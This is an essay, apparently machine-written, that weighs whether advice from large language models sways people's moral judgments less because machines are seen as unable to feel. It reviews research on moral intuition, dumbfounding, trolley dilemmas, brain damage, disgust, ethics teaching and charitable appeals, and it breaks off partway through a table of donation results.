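# Emotional detachment and the influence of large language models on moral questions

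## The argument and its premises

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in natural language. People use them for help with code and recipes, and also for moral advice. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to study whether this advice changes people's moral views. One reason to expect little change is that moral judgment seems to depend on feeling, and people tend to regard machines as unable to feel.

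Suppose someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. The seller asks a chatbot whether to break the promise. The chatbot answers that keeping it will strengthen the relationship, that trust and integrity matter more than the money, and that the uncle's gratitude will bring more joy than an extra $100. A friend might well give the same advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants in the United Kingdom this dilemma along with similar advice. They think people are far more likely to ask an LLM about family obligations than about the life-and-death dilemmas common in moral psychology.

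Does the advice carry less weight with the seller because a machine gave it? The argument for thinking so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral judgment rests largely on intuition and feeling.
2. Moral positions therefore move mainly when an influence engages feeling, and bare reasons seldom do this.
3. People see machines as having little capacity to feel.
4. An adviser whom people see this way engages their feelings less and earns less of their moral trust.
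5. So advice from LLMs has less influence on people's moral positions.

This version of the argument follows Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), who discuss it in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* but do not endorse it. They concluded that existing theories gave conflicting predictions about whether conversations with an LLM could shift people's moral inclinations. Their reasons for doubt were the emotional nature of moral judgment, the perceived emotional detachment of LLMs, and algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to distrust or discount advice because it comes from a machine. But they also noted that people might listen more openly to a machine because they don't suspect it of hidden motives.

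The first two premises draw mainly on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) defined a moral judgment as an evaluation of someone's action or character as good or bad, by the standard of virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of liking or disliking, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious, effortful and step-by-step. Haidt proposed that it usually comes after the judgment, to defend it. On this account, when one person's arguments change another's mind, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not by logical force.

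Haidt presented this as a plausible proposal about how people judge, not as an established finding or as advice on how they should. He also counted intuition as a form of cognition, so his contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition. Premise 1 therefore covers more than strong emotion. It applies even if the laptop seller feels only faint discomfort at the thought of letting the uncle down. This breadth causes a problem later in the argument, because if a plain reminder that the seller gave his word can produce that discomfort, the reminder engages feeling in the sense that premise 2 requires, and it is less clear why the adviser should need to have feelings.

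Premises 3 and 4 draw on research into mind perception, the study of which mental capacities people attribute to others. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, uses the field's two standard dimensions: agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as pain and fear. Bigman and Gray reasoned that people regard a complete human mind, one that can both think and feel, as a qualification for making moral decisions, and so would see machines as unqualified. They were writing about machines that make decisions themselves, for instance about parole or a missile strike, whereas the laptop seller only listens to a machine's advice and still makes the decision. Their reasoning supports premise 4 only if people who would not let a machine decide a moral matter also give its advice less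 weight, and someone could accept the reasoning but consistently reject that assumption.

Premise 4 makes two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that an adviser who seems unfeeling arouses less emotion in the listener. This matters only if the first two premises are true, since a listener persuaded by reasons alone does not need an emotional push. The second is that people withhold moral trust from such an adviser, which could reduce its influence even if moral judgment were purely a matter of reasoning. Haidt's model contains another reason to expect machines to have a weak effect. Knowing that a friend or ally has judged something wrong can sway a person without any argument, and a chatbot could not sway users this way if they did not regard it as a friend or ally.

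### Three senses of detachment

"Emotional detachment" can mean that a machine has no feelings, that people believe it has none, or that its words are unemotional. The argument depends on the second meaning.

The argument depends on perceived experience, meaning how much capacity to feel people attribute to the adviser. Whether any current system actually feels is an open question, but the argument doesn't require an answer. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that scientists still dispute whether AI systems are conscious, and that people's tendency to see mental states in these systems does not depend on whether the systems have them. If a chatbot did feel something and nobody believed it, its users would respond as they would to a chatbot without feelings. Premise 3 would be false of users who were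 convinced that a chatbot had feelings, even if it had none, and the conclusion would not follow for them.

How emotional a passage sounds is also separate from whether readers think its writer has emotions. The passage advising the seller to keep the promise, which an OpenAI model called GPT-4o wrote for Landes and colleagues, mentions trust, gratitude and joy. The same model also wrote a passage in favour of breaking it, which focuses on market value and what another $100 could buy. A reader could be certain that GPT-4o feels nothing and still find one passage warmer than the other. Similarly, people can read a philosopher's dry paragraph about promises without concluding that philosophers have no emotions.

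Warm wording might influence people by persuading them that the machine has feelings, which would raise perceived experience. Or it might move them directly, as a printed charity appeal can move someone who gives no thought to who wrote it. If such direct effects are common, a machine could engage people's feelings even while they are sure it has none, and the first half of premise 4 would be harder to defend.

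Experimenters can easily change belief and delivery together. In a study by Bigman and Gray, participants heard a recording of a medical computer called HealthComp. One version said in an expressionless computer voice that it had no emotions, and the other said in an expressive voice that it could experience them. If participants had responded differently to the two versions, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the difference came from their beliefs about HealthComp and how much from its voice.

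### What counts as influence

Moral persuasion is a change in someone's moral judgment caused by a message, a piece of advice or a conversation. Much of the relevant research uses methods from the study of advice-taking, in which a person gives an answer, hears what an adviser thinks, and can then revise it. Colombatto and colleagues did this with factual questions. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) explain in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that researchers in this field think of influence as the weight people give to the adviser's judgment relative to their own. Someone who first estimates 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 percent of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. Moral dilemmas have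 no agreed correct answer, but a slider between the two options can record a shift in much the same way.

A person can follow advice without seeing the point of it. The seller might keep the promise because the chatbot said so. This is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Or the seller might think about the uncle's trust, find that it matters, and drop the idea of selling online. Landes and colleagues stress that people can accept a good reason even from a source they distrust, because they are relying on their own assessment of it. Loss of moral trust should therefore reduce deference more than it reduces persuasion by reasons. The two can also occur together, when a person is swayed partly by the reasons and partly by the adviser's standing.

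Changes also differ in how deep they go. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates a model from the 1950s that separates three processes of social influence. In compliance, people accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the new behaviour tends to appear only when the source of the influence can observe it. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and the change shows when that relationship is on their mind. In internalization, they accept it because it fits their own values, and the change no longer depends on the source. To tell the processes apart, Kelman measured people's attitudes under three conditions: with the source watching, with the source only in mind, and with neither.

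In Kelman's model, internalization is most likely when the influencer has credibility, which consists of expertness and trustworthiness. If premise 4 is right and people do not trust a machine on moral matters, the model gives a reason to expect little internalization from its advice. Compliance is not an obvious substitute, because a chatbot can offer few rewards or punishments. However, participants in an experiment may want to please the researcher, and their answers straight after a chat could reflect that. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues asked their participants again two weeks later. The delay helps, but some participants may still remember and repeat their earlier answers.

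### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion is that LLM advice has less influence, but the premises do not make clear what it is being compared with. The conclusion could mean that LLMs hardly change people's moral views at all, that they change them less than a human giving the same advice would, or that they change them less than the same LLM would if people thought it could feel. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

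To test whether LLMs hardly change people's moral views, researchers need to know what people would have judged without one. Lyu and colleagues built two versions of an LLM, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. People's answers can change when they see the same questions repeatedly, but this should affect both groups equally, so a difference between the groups would still be informative. Their second study, with 274 people, added a group that judged the dilemmas without any LLM. Other experimenters skip the baseline and give opposite advice to different people. A difference between the two groups' judgments shows that advice had an effect, but not whether the advice in favour,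 the advice against, or both produced it.

The claim that LLMs have almost no influence is also the one that the premises support least. According to the premises, moral judgment rests "largely" on feeling, reasons "seldom" suffice, and people see "little" feeling in machines. These are matters of degree, so they can support a claim that LLMs persuade less than some other adviser, but not a claim that they fail to persuade. A sound experiment in which an LLM substantially changed moral judgments would refute the claim of almost no influence, but it would not refute either comparison.

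Comparing an LLM's influence with a human's requires an experiment that varies the source label, which tells participants who wrote the advice, while keeping the advice itself the same. In their first study, Landes and colleagues showed people six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants read that the adviser was ChatGPT-4o, and others that it was Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50, the self-interested option, to 50, the altruistic one. If the machine label weakened advice, the gap between people who received altruistic advice and people who received self-interested advice would be smaller under ChatGPT's name than under the philosopher's. Comparing average answers under the two labels would not show this, because weaker advice would move answers less in both directions.

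Krügel and colleagues used the same method on a sacrificial dilemma, an invented case in which harming one person would save several others. In their dilemma, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. They took answers that ChatGPT had given and created eight conditions by varying whether the advice was for or against pushing, whether it came with an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". If they had compared ChatGPT's answers with answers written by human advisers, the wording would have varied along with the source, and the comparison would have reflected the quality of the advice as much as people's willingness to follow each source.

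A weaker effect under the machine label would be consistent with the argument but would not establish it, because a label changes more than perceived feeling. A doctorate in philosophy, for example, suggests expertise. Krügel and colleagues also describe a reason for discounting chatbots that is unrelated to emotion. On matters of judgment, people prefer advisers who resemble them, apparently because they assume that similar people reason as they do, and a chatbot resembles them less than any stranger does. Equal influence under the two labels would also be hard to interpret. A machine might lose some influence because people think it cannot feel and regain the same amount because they think it has no personal motive.

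The most direct way to examine the premises is to compare an LLM that people think cannot feel with the same LLM when they think it can. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) offers a model for the method. All participants talked to the same conversational AI, but some first heard that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative ones, and some that it had none. However, the study varied beliefs about motives rather than feelings, and someone can believe that a program aims at its users' welfare without believing that it feels anything for them.

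An easier approach is to measure beliefs instead of changing them. Colombatto and colleagues asked each participant how capable ChatGPT was of states such as fear, guilt and happiness, and compared the ratings with how often that person took its advice. But people who see feelings in ChatGPT may also differ from others in other ways, such as how much they use it, and any of these differences could explain a correlation. A direct test would be to tell half of a group of laptop sellers that the chatbot can feel and the other half that it cannot, check that they believed it, give everyone the same paragraph about the promise, and compare how much the two groups' judgments changed.

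## How far moral judgment rests on intuition and feeling

Suppose the laptop seller decides that breaking the promise would be wrong and feels uneasy about having considered it. The unease might only accompany the judgment, perhaps as a result of it, or it might cause the judgment. Or it might be part of the judgment, so that someone who felt nothing about broken promises could not really judge them wrong. Premise 1, that moral judgment rests largely on intuition and feeling, could mean any of these, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

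### Haidt's six links

Haidt's social intuitionist model is mainly about what causes moral judgments, and it has four common causal links and two rarer ones. In the intuitive judgment link, the thought of letting the uncle down immediately makes the seller feel that doing so would be wrong. In the post hoc reasoning link, the seller then looks for arguments to support that verdict, such as that a promise is a promise and that the family would find out. Haidt compared a person at this stage to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

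The other two common links connect one person's judgment to another's. In reasoned persuasion, the seller puts these arguments to someone else, such as a sister who thinks that $300 is obviously better than $200. Haidt thought that moral arguments rarely persuade anyone, and that they do so only by prompting a new intuition. "The family would find out" might persuade the sister because it makes her picture the uncle hearing the news. In social persuasion, a friend's disapproval is enough to influence someone without any argument. Sometimes it produces only outward conformity, but Haidt believed that it often changes what people privately think.

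The rarer links let a person change a moral judgment alone. In the reasoned judgment link, someone reaches a verdict by logic and overrides the first intuition. Haidt expected this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. If the intuition is strong, the person may state the reasoned verdict while still feeling the original intuition. In the private reflection link, thinking about a case brings up a second intuition that conflicts with the first, usually because the person imagines being in someone else's position. The seller might picture waiting a week for a laptop and then learning that a stranger had bought it.

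Reasons therefore matter more in this model than its reputation suggests, as long as they come from another person or trigger a new intuition. Haidt described a moral discussion as a repeated cycle in which each side judges, finds arguments and presents them to the other. He expected the two sides to move closer together if at least one started without a strong intuition, but he expected argument to achieve little or drive them further apart if both started with strong and opposite intuitions, as in a debate about abortion. By this account, the seller, who feels only mild discomfort, should be fairly easy to persuade.

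Haidt acknowledged that researchers had established each link for some kinds of judgment, but not necessarily for moral ones. Some of his moral evidence came from interviews in the United States and Brazil, in which he and two colleagues asked about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much watching such an act would bother people predicted their condemnation better than their claims about harm did. This correlation does not prove that the feelings came first. People may hate to watch an act because they already think it is wrong. Haidt himself had criticised other psychologists for treating a correlation between beliefs and moral judgments as proof that the beliefs came first.

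### Judgments without reasons

The most famous evidence for the model is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral judgment but cannot find a reason for it. In a study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 percent of the students said this was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged the others' objections, pointing out that nobody was harmed, but the figure rose only to 32 percent. Many students said they couldn't explain their view and just knew the act was wrong.

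Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that such students did have reasons but had learned during the interview not to mention them. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found parts of the story. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

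They then ran a version of the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their minds after hearing the counterarguments, and 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the original standard, these 15 were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 still refused to believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out this mismatch to 17 of them, all agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

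In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who truly lacked a reason to object, because they accepted that the siblings had caused no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it hurts someone. Only 14 of 53 met both conditions, and four of those 14 had condemned the siblings. After follow-up interviews, just one still condemned them without resolving the inconsistency.

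McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire does not show that it produced the judgment. In their largest study, 125 of 502 people saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, yet 66 of those 125 endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it. They added that Royzman and colleagues also put social pressure on people by confronting them with their inconsistencies in the follow-up interviews.

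McHugh and colleagues therefore credited people with a reason only if they had also mentioned it without a prompt. For reasons about harm, people also had to apply the same principle consistently to other risky activities, such as boxing. By this test, 345 people had no reason, and 69 of them (20 percent) said the act was wrong but they could not think why. Under the rules Royzman and colleagues had used, the figure was 9 out of 84.

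The boxing test is probably too strict. Someone can accept the risks of boxing and still object to incest because they think it harms families, and McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Still, some people in their studies admitted they had no reason for their judgment. Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested.

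Moral dumbfounding also occurs outside Western student samples and on subjects other than sexual taboos. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found it in China, in India and in a sample drawn mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Among 181 Indian participants, 18 percent gave the dumbfounded answer about Julie and Mark, and 26 percent gave it about pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. The second figure is striking because people could have cited an obvious harm in the bridge case.

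McHugh, Zhang and colleagues attribute dumbfounding to habit. Through repetition, people learn to class certain acts as wrong, often without discussing why, and a rule they first applied with careful thought can also become automatic. If this explanation is right, a judgment can be quick and hard to explain without having started as a feeling. Dumbfounding would then be evidence that some moral judgments are intuitive, but only weak evidence that emotion produces them.

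In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, students who felt more disgust at the story were more likely to condemn the siblings. But disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would suffer. This suggests that the judgment came from beliefs about harm rather than from disgust, but the researchers allow that people may first judge an act wrong and then infer that it is harmful.

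### Dilemmas and brain damage

Sacrificial dilemmas have produced better evidence about causes. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the case that Krügel and colleagues used, saving the five means pushing a man off a bridge. Each action kills one person and saves five, yet many people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

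The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the difference with a dual-process theory, which Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. One process is emotional and automatic, and the other is controlled thinking that can override it. The idea of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong negative emotion, so people tend to reject it. Flipping the switch arouses less emotion, and people rely more on weighing the costs and benefits. On this account, controlled reasoning regularly helps form moral judgments, whereas Haidt expected solitary reasoning to matter only rarely.

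Psychologists now dispute how clearly the two processes can be separated. Tamura and colleagues cite evidence that some people reach the utilitarian answer intuitively, even in emotionally charged dilemmas. They also point out that the theory covers how people form a first judgment but not how they revise it. When they showed 130 people ChatGPT's arguments against the answers those people had given, about a third switched sides in each dilemma, so the judgments that supposedly depend more on emotion were no harder to change.

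If emotion makes people refuse to push the man, people with blunted emotions should refuse less often. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction with six patients who had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain needed for normal social emotions. The patients showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, but their general intelligence was largely intact. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

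The patients, a healthy group and another brain-damaged group judged 50 invented scenarios. The three groups gave similar answers to "impersonal" moral dilemmas such as the switch, but differed on "personal" ones such as the footbridge. The whole difference came from 13 scenarios in which a direct harm would bring a larger benefit, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. In these scenarios, the patients' odds of approving the harmful act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

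In the other eight personal scenarios, the harmful act had no such justification, as when someone abandons a baby to avoid caring for it. Every patient rejected all of these acts, although healthy raters had found the eight scenarios about as emotional as the other 13. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, one against harming others and one in favour of the greatest total welfare. Both rules forbid abandoning the baby, but they conflict in the bridge case. On this interpretation, emotion helps people decide hard cases where such rules conflict, but they can recognise plain wrongs with very little emotion.

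Six patients are a small sample, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists studies that found the same tendency in other patients with frontal brain injuries and in people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Researchers have also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal because people sweat slightly more. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012), healthy people who reacted more strongly to such dilemmas were less willing to endorse harm for the greater good, while patients with ventromedial damage approved of the harm without first showing this reaction.

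Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin conductance showed more arousal.

Evidence from brain damage is hard to interpret, however, because the damage rarely removes only one ability. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reports that patients with ventromedial damage also tend to ignore intentions when they judge attempted or accidental harm. Some of their unusual judgments may therefore come from difficulty in thinking about other minds. Their utilitarian answers are ambiguous too, since a person may approve of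 pushing the man out of concern for the five or out of indifference to him. Researchers try to separate these two motives with a technique called process dissociation.

Patients with ventromedial damage can still react emotionally, as their behavior in the ultimatum game suggests. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both findings. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens concern for others and also makes it harder for patients to control their anger when they are personally provoked. This is plausible, but it means the evidence is about particular emotions in particular situations,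 and does not show what a general loss of feeling would do to moral judgment.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

Experimenters can also change how healthy people feel and test whether their moral judgments change too. Many have used incidental disgust, which is disgust at something unrelated to the act being judged, such as an unpleasant smell or taste. If feelings drive moral judgments, a disgusted person might mistake the disgust for a reaction to the act and condemn it more harshly.

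In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the results of 50 published and unpublished studies. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that find none. Correcting for it reduced the estimate to −0.01. The uncorrected figure was probably too high for another reason as well, because many of the experiments had changed other things along with disgust. They concluded that the results count against strong claims about feeling as a cause of moral judgment.

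The link between disgust and morality looks stronger when researchers measure people's dispositions. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who feel disgust more easily tend to judge moral matters somewhat more harshly (a correlation of 0.23). But a strict upbringing, for example, could produce both tendencies without either causing the other.

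The failure of the disgust experiments does limited damage to premise 1. The seller's unease is about the uncle and the promise, while disgust at a bad smell in the room is unrelated to either, and people may be good at setting such feelings aside. An emotion about the act could still affect the judgment, as the brain-damage studies suggest. But if other emotions work like disgust, an adviser would have to influence the seller's feelings about the uncle or the promise, because merely changing the seller's mood should have little effect on the judgment.

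### What the argument needs

There is plenty of evidence that feelings accompany moral judgments, but the argument about machines requires feelings to be a cause of them, because Premise 2 is that moral positions change mainly when an influence engages feeling. If the seller first became convinced that the sale was wrong and only then felt uneasy, a chatbot could have convinced the seller, and the unease would have followed.

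The evidence that emotion plays a causal role in moral judgment is strongest for a narrow set of cases, those that require seriously injuring one person to benefit others. The laptop seller's problem involves no such injury. Patients with ventromedial damage judged even the switch dilemma normally, so there is little reason to assume that a choice between an uncle's trust and an extra $100 depends on the same emotional reaction. Strong feelings may determine how people judge some everyday conflicts, especially within families, but research on the footbridge dilemma does not establish this.

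Some philosophers have long claimed that feelings partly constitute moral judgments. Royzman and colleagues quote David Hume, who held that to call an action vicious is to say only that one has "a feeling or sentiment" on contemplating it. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues quote a modern version from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that judging something morally bad means recognising an aversive response to it.

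The patients who refused to abandon a baby look like counterexamples, since they condemned the act despite severely reduced guilt and empathy. A defender of Hume could answer that they had enough feeling left, or that they were only reporting what society forbids. People do sometimes answer moral questions that way. One student whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that others would disapprove. Researchers cannot easily distinguish a sincere moral judgment from a report of a norm in experiments of this kind, so the philosophical question remains open.

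The argument about machines does not depend on how far moral judgment rests on feeling. Even if a moral judgment is partly a feeling, a new fact can change both at once. If the seller learned that the uncle had already turned down another laptop, breaking the promise might both seem worse and feel worse.

Premise 1 is therefore better supported as a claim about intuition than as a claim about feeling. People make many moral judgments quickly and sometimes cannot explain them. But the argument is about machines that seem unable to feel, so it relies on the claim about feeling, for which the evidence is narrower.

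Even if a listener's moral judgments rested entirely on emotion, it would not follow that the speaker has to feel anything or seem to. Koenigs and colleagues presented their dilemmas as text on a screen, with no speaker whose feelings the readers could share. When ten healthy people rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, those in the personal dilemmas still averaged 5.9.

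Reasoned persuasion in Haidt's model could work the same way. A chatbot that mentions the laptop the uncle turned down might trigger the intuition as well as a sister could. Social persuasion does depend on who is speaking, but being a friend is different from being able to feel, since strangers have feelings too. Even if listeners judge by emotion, the argument still needs the first claim in premise 4, that an adviser who seems unfeeling arouses less emotion, to show that a machine adviser has weak influence.

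## Whether arguments alone change moral positions

According to premise 2, people change their moral positions mainly when something engages their feelings, and reasons alone seldom change them. Researchers have tested this by giving people reasons against their own moral decisions, teaching them moral philosophy, and comparing arguments with emotional appeals. In these studies the persuasion came from other people or printed text, so the results show what arguments can do without a language model involved.

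### Reasons read after a decision

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest support for the premise. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read and rated reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. For example, a laptop seller who chose the $300 over the promise to the uncle might read only that the uncle is counting on the promise, or only that he could easily find another laptop.

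People who read only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Participants were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it, whichever reasons they read. The first decision accounted for most of the variance in the final one, and the reasons for relatively little.

The group that read supporting reasons is an important comparison because people also change their moral judgments when nobody has argued with them. Some of the reversals that follow an argument would therefore have happened without it. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports research in which participants judged the same dilemmas three times. Those who changed an answer the second time were more likely than others to change again the third time. People who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it accounted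 for only a small share of the changes.

Stanley and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to motivated thinking, since participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. But someone who chose an option because the case for it seemed better would naturally rate that case higher afterwards, even without motivated thinking. If the seller had thought about the uncle's disappointment before deciding, reading about it would add nothing new.

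A small effect of reasons does not imply a large effect of feelings. Premise 2 compares the two, so supporting it would take evidence that emotional appeals reverse decisions that reasons do not change. People may stick to moral decisions once they have made them, whatever anyone says or shows them.

The strength of the first reaction may also matter. In experiments with trolley dilemmas, considering arguments against the usual answer shifted people's judgments much more in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Haidt's model predicts this pattern, but Tamura and colleagues found that people were no harder to persuade on the more emotional dilemmas.

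### Time to think, and a counterexample

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, reported that thinking harder changes moral judgments. In their first experiment, some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, before judging moral dilemmas. These participants gave more utilitarian answers than the others. However, the research-methods group FORRT lists two failed replications of the paper, and in at least one, taking the test first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

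The second experiment bears more directly on premise 2. Participants read a story like that of Julie and Mark, and either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings' behaviour was acceptable. The strong argument produced more acceptance than the weak one, but only among people who had two minutes to think before answering. This suggests that good reasons can weaken even a judgment that people usually make with disgust, if they have time to absorb them. But Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, and other psychologists now cite their results as evidence that intuition drives moral judgment. The 2012 finding is too fragile to rely on heavily.

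A more promising method is to show people that their own views conflict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, gave people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle a dilemma in which the overwhelming majority reject the action that would do the most good. A familiar example of such a dilemma is whether to kill a healthy patient so that five others can have the organs. After judging the study's dilemma, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and in a second test the change lasted for hours.

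Changing a moral belief to resolve an inconsistency seems like reasoning, but it also fits Haidt's account of reasoned persuasion, in which the counterexample triggers an intuition that the act is wrong and people revise their principle to match. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that intuitions can change abstract principles than that arguments can change intuitions. It does show that a short description of a case can change a moral belief, whoever supplies it.

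### Courses in moral philosophy

Reading a paragraph for a few minutes may be a poor test of whether arguments can change moral views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner et al., 2023) followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton University and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated how acceptable they found practices such as eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. Across the 12 issues the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than those of the comparison group. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue.

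The students also rated how much each judgment rested on "intuition/emotion" and on "deliberation/analysis". Their views tended to change more when they came to rely less on intuition. Greater reliance on deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with a change of view. Oktar and colleagues infer that reasons and evidence can change moral views by giving people grounds to doubt their own reactions. This differs from Haidt's reasoned persuasion, because the argument discredits an existing intuition and does not need to create a new one. If they are right, an influence can change a moral position by leading people to rely less on their feelings.

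However, the statistical evidence for this mechanism is weak. A one-point drop in reliance on intuition was associated with only 0.04 points of additional change in a view, and reliance on intuition fell only 0.23 points more among the philosophy students than in the comparison group. On average, the measured drop explains very little of the course's effect on students' views, though the link was stronger among students who initially relied heavily on intuition.

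The students had chosen the course, and a semester of classes exposes people to their classmates' opinions as well as to arguments. Oktar and colleagues think conformity is unlikely to explain the change, because the instructor kept his views private. Also, on the two issues where opinions changed most, meat and luxury spending, students began in broad agreement and ended more divided.

Other ethics courses seem to have similar or larger effects. Oktar and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 studies of business ethics courses, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and one of 150 studies of science ethics courses, with an average of 0.48. These effects partly reflect students learning what a profession expects. For example, a researcher who learns that a study needs ethics board approval may not have changed any moral conviction.

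People can also change their answers on a questionnaire without changing their behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) looked for effects on what students bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. According to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, meat then fell from 52 to 45 percent of meal-plan spending in the meat group, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring.

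Some psychologists are wary of a drop as large as seven percentage points after a single class. Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out an unknown confounding factor. Schwitzgebel himself suspected that social influence had the largest effect, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarians and made vegetarianism look achievable. He ranked the emotional force of the video next and the argument last. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part.

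In a second study by the same team, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". As in the first study, the students bought less meat. The repeated result makes a fluke less likely, but it does not settle the disagreement between Schwitzgebel and his co-authors, because students who discuss an argument in class are exposed to both reasons and social influence. This matters a good deal for premise 2. If discussion among classmates caused the change, the meat studies support Haidt's social persuasion link and provide little evidence about the effect of argument alone.

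### An argument against a photograph

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, made the comparison needed to test premise 2. They analyzed the choices of 975 American adults, who each had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a highly rated global poverty charity.

One group read a version of an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer: almost everyone thinks we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and faraway children's lives matter just as much, so we should use some of the money we spend on luxuries to save them. This group also read an evolutionary explanation of why nearby children move us more, and a suggestion that we need not act on this bias. Another group saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped. Two more groups received both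 appeals in different orders, and a control group received neither.

| What participants saw | Average donation |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| Argument only | $41.83 |
| Photograph only | $45.51 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |

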